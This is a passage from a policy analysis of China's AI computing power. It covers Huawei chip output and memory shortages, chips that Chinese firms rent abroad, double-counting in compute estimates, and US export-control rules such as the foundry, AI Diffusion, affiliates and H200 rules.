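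City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei has also said customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes". If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. ChinaTalk had estimated earlier in the year that Huawei had produced about 650,000, which would leave a reasonable number, up to about 266,000, for smaller servers.

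Production targets are a poor guide to output at Huawei's rivals. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware said this would depend on SMIC's capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IDC put Cambricon's share of the market in the first half at 5% of 2.008 million chips, or about 100,000.

### Memory in late 2026

News from the second half of 2026 suggests that Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. The 240,000 chips in its estimate need 960,000 working stacks. In late October, CXMT was still preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the type used in many current AI chips, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT needed two to four times as many wafers for each good stack. In tests, its memory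 performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. But Huawei was shipping chips with what it called its own HBM, without naming who made it. Huawei might have an undisclosed Chinese supplier, or be using more foreign memory than Epoch assumes. A teardown of a 950DT could help settle this, as one did for the 910C.

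Huawei's prices and sales limits also suggest a shortage. The company raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and was limiting sales abroad (Boursorama, *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*).

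The shortage will probably ease slowly. Epoch expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output, if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise this to about 11%, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

### Counting chips and counting performance

If every chip counts the same, other suppliers more than made up for the fall in Nvidia's shipments to China. IDC's figures show that Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44% in a year, to 678,000, while shipments of all AI chips rose by about 5%. Huawei and four other Chinese companies supplied 47% of the total, and smaller Chinese companies supplied some of the rest.

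Huawei can more than replace the computing power of the H20s, the weakened Nvidia chips that the United States used to let China buy. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, about four times that of all the H20s China bought. But Epoch expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s worldwide in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of what Chinese companies could compete to buy in an open market.

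A rising chip count can also overstate progress. A 910C counts as about 0.77 H100-equivalents (H100e), while a 950 counts as about 0.5 because its dies are smaller. If Huawei replaced every 910C with a 950, it would need to make about 50% more chips to keep its total computing power the same.

H100e figures leave out memory speed, networking and software, and each changes the comparison in a different way:

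- **Memory.** The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C. This is adequate for processing a user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but slow for generating the answer. The 950DT manages 4 terabytes per second, similar to an H100. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would have nearly 200 times less arithmetic speed than Nvidia's, but only 71 times less memory speed.
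- **Networking.** Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its current system joins 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and the next one joins 8,192. In the larger system, distant chips have to share connections, and Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much this slows them down.
- **Software.** Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are years behind Nvidia's. Epoch recounts that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run.

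Chinese chips have so far replaced imports more for running models than for training them. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and similar companies still trained largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Xu, whose company sells the chip, expects many Chinese developers to begin training on it in 2027.

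### Is it US controls or Chinese policy?

Chinese companies may buy fewer Nvidia chips because of US export controls or because of China's own restrictions. China requires companies to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that comply with US rules, and it has blocked or discouraged purchases over security concerns. Either government can stop a sale on its own, so when both object, it's impossible to tell from sales figures which government's restrictions reduced purchases.

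MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which retells a 2025 Bloomberg report, mentions Beijing's pressure on buyers alongside Nvidia's disclosure that it had sold no H20 chips in China in its latest quarter. But that quarter ended in July 2025, before the US government approved sales in August, so the US restriction is enough to explain the lack of sales. Weak sales after August would be better evidence that Chinese policy was reducing demand, although buyers may also have feared that the US government would change its policy again.

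Both the Chinese and US governments seem to have held back H200 sales to China. In spring 2026, disputes at Chinese customs and US demands to monitor how buyers used the chips were delaying shipments that already had US licences, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. Chinese officials were also urging companies to buy domestic chips. By autumn, H200 sales to China still made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The January 2026 change in US policy was therefore not enough to restore Nvidia's sales.

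Even Nvidia's remaining share is disputed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it fell to zero, while IDC puts it at 34%. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included smuggled chips. Smuggling is unlikely to account for all 678,000 chips, since Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined was 466,000. Some may be less powerful models that need no licence, or chips that distributors already had in stock.

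China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the AI chip controls. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 and made replacing foreign chips a goal of Made in China 2025, an industrial plan it published in 2015. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls.

### What would SMIC have become?

Controls on chips help Chinese manufacturers, because more Chinese companies order from Huawei when they cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. But controls on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC from buying the best machines, which leaves Huawei with fewer and worse chips to sell. The argument over whether the policy has backfired is largely about which effect is bigger.

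AI Frontiers argues that the equipment controls matter more. In 2019, SMIC failed to get an ASML machine that would have been its first to use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest circuits. If the sale had gone through, the article argues, SMIC would probably have bought many more, and the Chinese government would have invested heavily in its expansion. SMIC would then have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC, ahead of Samsung and Intel. CXMT would also have been better placed to make HBM. Competitors would have expected lower profits and invested less.

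The first steps in this argument are strong. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. But having the machines would not have guaranteed SMIC second place, since Samsung and Intel both have them and have still struggled to keep up with TSMC. SMIC would also have had fewer orders for AI chips if Chinese companies had remained free to buy from Nvidia.

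The opposing argument is that controls gave Chinese companies a reason to develop suppliers they would otherwise have ignored. Xu said in 2025 that the restrictions had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that Chinese planners learned from repeated changes in US policy that they could not rely on American chips, and that Washington loosened its rules in January 2026 only after Beijing had committed the money to replace those chips. Its main example is China's third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion. But the state launched that fund in May 2024, after the 2022 and 2023 rules and before the reversals over the H20 and H200, so it could have been a response to those rules but not to the reversals.

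There is better evidence that controls have changed the direction of Chinese investment. Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors, which would fit more of them into the same area without EUV machines. US rules do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Stacking gets around one foreign supplier but relies on another, and Huawei does not plan to use it in its AI chips until 2030.

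Both arguments can be partly right, because controls may have made Chinese companies try harder while reducing what those efforts achieve. CEIAS, a European think tank, estimates that Chinese processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC and that CXMT is three to four years behind the leading memory makers. To know whether controls widened or narrowed those gaps, we would need to know how big they would have been without controls. Huawei is struggling to meet demand, which suggests that, for now, the limits on supply outweigh the extra orders.

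### Software as a substitute

Developers can also make up for missing chips with methods that need fewer of them. A method that halves the arithmetic required to train a model has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an early example of using software to get more out of limited hardware. Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, had just released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that performed as well as leading open models, and said it had trained it on H20s. The researchers found several such techniques in the published training code. The model was a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Tencent stored many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and divided the model across many chips in a way that reduced the memory each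 one needed.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that software had undermined controls based on hardware thresholds. Tencent's case shows that a company could train a good model on H20s, but it provides little evidence about the cost. Gupta and colleagues described the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but on BIS's measure it has 15%. Tencent would therefore need about 6,700 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s, and its techniques also work on an H100.

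By 2025 Chinese models scored close to American ones on standard tests. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success partly to real technical advances and partly to failures in the early controls. Serving users was harder. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it, presumably because it did not have enough chips. Yet AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, often in badly run data centres. If that was roughly true, better management could have replaced a lot of imports.

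In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers. The model has up to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) but uses only about 37 billion of them at a time. This greatly reduces the arithmetic for each answer, although the chips must still hold the whole model in memory.

The software that runs a finished model matters just as much. Epoch cites a test in which the same Nvidia system, responding to users at the same speed, produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than the gap between many generations of chips. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong incentive to find such gains, and their work on Ascend helps Huawei improve CANN.

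Software gains do not necessarily close the gap with the United States. Suppose a Chinese developer has computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips and an American developer has the equivalent of 1 million. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the Chinese developer can do what used to take 200,000, but the American developer still has ten times as much capacity. Efficiency gains therefore undermine a control meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability. They do much less to undermine a control meant to preserve an American lead, unless Chinese developers find methods that Americans cannot copy or are slow to adopt.

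### Why a good model does not reveal its chips

A strong Chinese model can't show that its developer has export-restricted chips or that it no longer needs them, though people often take it as evidence of one or the other. A finished model is a large set of numbers, and developers can produce a model of the same quality on many kinds of hardware.

Published training code reveals more about which chips a company used. Gupta and colleagues used Tencent's code to rule out chips. The code called a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips. It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. It also relied on a feature for sharing memory directly between chips, which Nvidia officially supports only on data-centre models. The remaining candidates included the A100 and H100, which Tencent could not legally import by then, and the H20, which it could.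 The researchers could not narrow the list further from the code, so they had to rely on Tencent's own statement.

Such statements are hard to check, and a company that used smuggled chips has a reason not to mention them. Adapting a model to run on Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek did with V4, does not show that the model was trained on them. Even a good estimate of the total computation used in training would not identify the hardware, because 1,000 H100s can do about as much in a month as 1,000 H20s can in nearly seven months.

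## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent abroad?

Chinese companies probably rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in data centres outside China, mostly in South-East Asia. The figure is rough because the cloud companies that could supply a better one don't publish it. The lowest estimate is 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and the theoretical ceiling is about 9 million.

### Why renting was generally lawful

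Before November 2026, Chinese companies needed a US licence to put advanced chips in their own data centres in countries such as Malaysia, but not to rent similar chips from local cloud providers there. The licence requirement applied to their own data centres because BIS looks at where the buyer's parent has its headquarters. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

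WilmerHale explains that BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity sends its customer no goods, software or technology, so the service was not subject to the EAR. Renting inside the United States was also lawful because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly avoid American data centres because US agencies can collect intelligence there more easily, but there is little information either way.

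BIS could have set conditions on remote use in its export licences for chips, but Tan says it had not done so. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rentals, but the bill has not become law.

Some rentals may have broken the older rules. In November 2026 BIS said that an existing rule required exporters to get a licence before supplying chips on behalf of a Chinese company. This included cases where the company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. The rule could affect the largest sites, such as the two big data centres that DayOne runs in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. That doesn't show a violation, because the customer's share of computing power may be different.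 But Nvidia seems to have noticed the risk, because in November it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

Renting servers abroad leaves no customs record in China, because only data crosses the border. *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers planned to train a model on rented servers and bring it back to China. The chip rules did not restrict anything in the suitcases.

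### What a cloud operator can see

A cloud operator can learn more than a chip seller about how customers use its chips, because it deals with them for as long as they rent. It has their names and payment details, and it measures their usage to bill them. Heim and Egan argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing already lets providers track and limit how much computing power each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on how cloud companies could help regulators, describes how providers could also work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, mostly from non-confidential information they already have.

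Finding out who is behind the customer is harder. A shell company can hide its owner, and a virtual private network can hide where a user logs in from. A developer can also split a training run among several data centres so that no single operator sees its full size. If the customer rents the capacity out again, the operator may know only the middleman. Tan adds that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

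Sometimes the operator knows who the user is, but the paperwork hides it from everyone else. The developer whose engineers carried the hard drives began renting from the Malaysian data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of end users, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian entity instead, which the companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered one in Kuala Lumpur, so an auditor who read only the contract would have seen one Malaysian company renting from another.

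### Documented rentals, and suspected breaches

A few rental deals have published chip counts. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is almost certainly the final customer in the Indosat chain. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan describes deals like these as legal. The developer in Malaysia rented about 300 servers, or 2,400 chips if each server had eight.

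The three deals add up to about 46,000 H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e and each chip in Malaysia as one. That is 7% of the lowest estimate of the total, so nearly all of the rented capacity must be elsewhere, where the evidence is less exact.

Most of the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad is probably in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's tracking of data centres to estimate that sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites have about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The size of a data centre is fairly easy to estimate, but ChinaTalk had to infer who uses it.

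Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. This is weak evidence that Chinese firms use restricted chips abroad, because the data centres could serve Malaysian customers or run on chips that no rule restricts. Tan's report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia is more relevant.

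Megaspeed's case involves both lawful rental and a suspected breach of export controls. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the company supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The US criminal investigation concerns whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, not these rentals. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on to destinations other than those companies had declared.

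Malaysia did not object to the rentals themselves. In June 2025 its trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that evading export controls was illegal.

### Working down from 20 million chips

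*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper limit on how much Chinese companies rent by taking all the advanced AI chips sold and subtracting those that these companies could not rent.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove chips sold to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services | 16 million |
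| Remove capacity that cloud companies provide to leading US AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort the remaining, mostly smaller, buyers | 9 million |

King's lower limit is about 670,000 H100 equivalents, based on press reports of Chinese companies renting US chips. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate.

The 9 million figure measures everything available for rent, so it would equal Chinese use only if Chinese firms rented all of it. Banks, universities, drug companies and non-Chinese start-ups also rent chips. The lower limit is about 7% of the 9 million. To make a better estimate, researchers would need to know what share of cloud companies' capacity goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies for that share, and none would give it.

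The figure is probably too high even as a ceiling, because cloud companies keep some chips for themselves. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Some of these run Google's own products and were never available to rent.

The starting figures are also estimates. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' spending on equipment. It puts the remaining sales in a category called "Other", which is the least certain because any mistake about the largest buyers changes it too. "Other" is also the most important category for this question, because it probably includes many of the smaller cloud companies in South-East Asia that rent to Chinese firms.

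King counts chips sold by the end of 2025 but subtracts US developers' data centres that opened as late as May 2026, assuming that chips take three to six months to test and install. If some of those data centres contain chips sold in 2026, King subtracts too much.

### Other estimates

In April 2026 ChinaTalk instead added up known and suspected rentals. Its simulation used a range of possible sizes for each project. The largest source of uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster run by Oracle in Johor. ChinaTalk then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. Like Epoch's detection rate for smuggling, this multiplier is largely a judgement.

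ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) and UA.News report an estimate that the Institute for Progress published in October. ChinaTalk released a new model in November.

| Estimate | Period | Rented H100e | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower limit | May 2026 | 670,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | 36% |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 | about 1 million | 24% |
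| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast before the November rule | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31% |

The three central estimates for 2026 are close, but they probably draw on many of the same press reports and data centre records. ChinaTalk's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If Chinese companies already rented 1.03 million H100e in April, and the Johor and Batam sites were adding 700,000 over ten months, the November figure should be well above 1.2 million. The April estimate was probably too high, or it included sites that were not yet running.

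The rented share fell in ChinaTalk's new model mainly because its estimate of China's total computing power grew. The estimated total was 2.8 million in April. If it is now about 6 million, the rented fifth would be 1.2 million. The Institute for Progress puts the total at 4.6 million. Researchers therefore disagree more about how much computing power China has in total than about how much it rents.

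Contracts can also overstate current use. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that in November Chinese AI companies were trying to secure more before the US rule arrived, which looks like stockpiling of rented capacity. Some deals fall through. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years but dropped the deal in early November, after US officials raised concerns.

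The rented chips may be more valuable than one would expect from their number. ChinaTalk's April article doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on them, because of delays in long-distance communication. This objection is weak because the chips in a training run communicate mainly with others in the same data centre, and the engineers with the hard drives had found a way to deliver the data. By November, ChinaTalk treated rented clusters as a third of the computing power that Chinese developers could use for their most advanced models.

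### Adding rented capacity without counting chips twice

ChinaTalk's April figures show how much rental changes the total.

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Total without rental | 1.82 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million |
| Total with rental | 2.84 million |

Renting chips abroad raises China's total computing power by 56%. King says that renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips (H100e) would raise it by more than 60%, but the increase would be 37% on ChinaTalk's figures. King's percentage implies that China had at most about 1.1 million H100e of its own. This is close to Epoch's figure for legal imports and domestic production alone, so King probably left out smuggled chips.

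ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing power China needs, but the result depends too much on one assumption to show whether Chinese firms rent a million H100e abroad. ChinaTalk calculated that Chinese AI services and training needed at least 558,000 H100e, then assumed that 20% of China's chips were working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 30% instead gives 1.9 million, almost exactly the total without rented chips.

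Double counting usually happens when someone mixes up owners and users. If ByteDance rents a chip from an American cloud company, the chip appears under the United States in a table of owners and under China in a table of users. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, and China owns 1.8 million of them and rents another 1 million from abroad. China then uses 2.8 million, and everyone else uses 17.2 million. Comparing the 2.8 million that China uses with the 18.2 million that everyone else owns counts the rented million twice and brings the world total to 21 million. Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

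A single group of chips can also appear in several announcements. Aivres's sale, Indosat's data centre and INF Tech's rental all involve the same 2,300 or so chips, so a researcher who added up sales, sites and contracts would count them three times. The safest method is to choose one date and assign each chip to whoever was using it then.

Megaspeed's chips are harder to classify as smuggled or rented. Epoch's list of smuggling cases includes 111,000 H100e of hardware missing from the company's sites, on the assumption that it went to China. An estimate of rentals based on Megaspeed's purchases would include the same hardware, on the assumption that it stayed in South-East Asia and served Chinese customers there. Until investigators find the hardware, a total that combines smuggling and rentals should include it only once.

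## How has missing information shaped the rules?

BIS often has to write rules without knowing where chips go or who uses them. It can restrict every sale that might lead to diversion, or only sales with a warning sign. It can also require sellers to find this information and refuse the sale if they can't. Since January 2025, BIS has increasingly made sellers responsible for finding it.

### The trade-off between broad and narrow rules

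In a made-up example, 1,000 foreign companies each order AI servers in a year, and 50 of them secretly plan to send theirs to China. BIS cannot tell which 50, but it knows how old each company is. Thirty of the smugglers and 95 of the 950 honest buyers are companies less than two years old. BIS could also ask every buyer to show who will use the servers, which 45 of the smugglers and 95 of the honest buyers could not do.

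| Rule | Diversions stopped | Diversions missed | Honest sales blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: block companies under two years old | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Broad: block everyone | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Information: block buyers who cannot show who the users are | 45 | 5 | 95 |

The broad rule stops 20 more diversions than the narrow rule but blocks 855 more honest sales, or about 43 for each extra diversion stopped. It is worth having only if a diverted order does more harm than 43 lost sales. That ratio depends on how common smuggling is, which BIS does not know. If 200 of the 1,000 buyers were smugglers and the same proportions used new companies, the broad rule would block nine more honest sales for each extra diversion it stopped. If only 10 were smugglers, it would block about 223.

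The information rule does better than the narrow one, but only while smugglers cannot fake the evidence. If 20 of the 45 smugglers learned to forge a convincing list of users, the rule would stop 25 diversions, fewer than the narrow rule. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used false documents and replica servers in a similar way.

Real rules are less absolute than these, because BIS can approve a licence for an honest buyer. But a review takes time, and BIS can still approve a smuggler or refuse an honest buyer if the application lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

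### The foundry rule: what will this processor become?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to help foundries identify chips that might need a licence by giving them a red flag to look for. From October 2023, the red flag was an order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a processor just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts bar foundries from analysing a customer's design files, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from those files anyway.

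In January 2025 BIS replaced the warning sign with a presumption. A foundry or packaging firm must now assume that a processor made with an advanced manufacturing process is a controlled data-centre chip, and that it needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has vetted the designer and put it on a list of approved designers.
- The designer counts as "authorised" because it meets published criteria, which include where it has its headquarters.
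- A packaging firm that BIS trusts confirms that the chip's transistor count is low enough.

BIS chose tests that companies in the supply chain can check, and said that companies had asked for clearer instructions. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm. Under the older approach, a foundry that didn't know whether a chip was restricted could believe its customer and ship, as long as it saw no red flag. If the new rule's presumption had applied when Sophgo ordered the processors that ended up in Huawei's chips, TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's own description of them.

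The burden falls on honest designers, who have to wait while BIS vets them. They originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval if they wanted to keep their authorised status during the review. Six days before that deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December, partly because it needed more time to process the applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

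In November 2026 BIS made the presumption harder to overcome. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging firms now have fewer options when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain, mostly allied, countries can count as authorised. Israel is not among them, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not yet approved. A designer's nationality is easy to check but is weak evidence of whether that company would help Huawei.

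### The AI Diffusion Rule: a licence for the whole world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest approach the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried. A smuggler can send chips to China through almost any country, so a list of risky countries will always have gaps. BIS therefore required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for sales it thought were low-risk. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also restricted exports of the unpublished weights (the learned numbers) of some of the most advanced AI models.

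One exception let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. It spared small buyers the paperwork, but enforcing the limit depended on knowing whether two customers were really one. A smuggler with ten shell companies could in principle have bought ten times the limit.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned companies early in 2026 that a later administration could start enforcing it, and added that the government was already applying many of the same customer checks in individual deals.

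BIS also had to explain what it was still enforcing. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the promise not to enforce the rule never covered chips for companies headquartered in China, because the licence requirement for those chips predated the rule.

The formal withdrawal in November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still claim authority over a chip made in Taiwan and sold in France, even though that sale doesn't normally need a licence.

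### The affiliates rule: who owns the buyer?

BIS must find a listed company's new subsidiary before it can add that subsidiary to the Entity List. The affiliates rule of September 2025 would remove that step by automatically covering foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed organisations, directly or through other companies. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%, the distributor is covered.

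The seller, rather than BIS, would need to know that the subsidiary exists. That is a reasonable demand when ownership records are public, but it is much harder to meet with a company like Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners even specialist researchers could not identify. Because the percentage is published, a listed company could also avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49% and keeping control by other means.

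The one-year suspension of the rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published that day, prolongs it to 10 January 2027. The restrictions will return after that unless BIS acts again.

BIS gave no real reason for extending the suspension. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the extension matches that of the US-China trade truce, in which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The gap in the Entity List therefore seems to remain open because the United States needs the minerals rather than because anyone has decided that hidden subsidiaries don't matter.

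It is less clear what sellers must do in the meantime. Crowell & Moring say the duty to look into a red flag about ownership still applies. But BIS suspended the rule's changes to several parts of the EAR, including the part that lists red flags. A cautious seller will ask about ownership anyway, because BIS can end the suspension without further notice.

### The H200 rule: would American customers go short?

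The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of sales to China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so BIS probably set the limits to fit existing products.

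To get a case-by-case review, the seller has to supply information that BIS lacks. Some of it, such as how powerful the chips are, is easy to verify. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller says. The laboratory must also be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale.

Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still refuses direct shipments from Taiwan to China by default, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first. This gives BIS an export filing and a chance to inspect the goods.

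The cap on sales is harder to check. A seller's exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 300,000 to China. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security states the cap as a share of products shipped, while the regulation itself uses total TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model with a fixed speed.

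To calculate the cap correctly, Nvidia needs to know which chips stayed in the United States. An American cloud company might install its servers in Malaysia, so if Nvidia counted every chip it sold to American companies, it would set the cap too high.

The supply certificate is harder still. The seller must certify that:

- exports to China will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of the seller's advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times;
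- the exports will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

The Institute for Progress criticised BIS for not providing a way to check this certificate. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts using "any methods it deems appropriate", which gives it the power to investigate but leaves the seller unsure what evidence would be enough.

The criticism is strong because the certificate partly concerns what would have happened without the Chinese orders. Suppose US customers wait six months for Nvidia's newest chips both before and after it starts making H200s for China. The Chinese orders could still have delayed US customers, because TSMC might otherwise have used the same production lines for the newer chips and cut the wait to five months. BIS would have to know what TSMC could have made instead, and TSMC's spare capacity is not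 in Nvidia's records.

Other conditions depend on the Chinese recipient. The recipient must describe how it screens its customers to prevent military users from accessing the chips remotely. If it rents out the chips, the seller must verify that the recipient will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. US officials would have great difficulty detecting a breach, because only a file would have to leave the recipient's data centre.

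BIS expected the rule to produce 100 more licence applications and 28.3 more hours of paperwork a year. That is 17 minutes per application, far too little for a file that covers US supply, foundry capacity, security and a list of remote users.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

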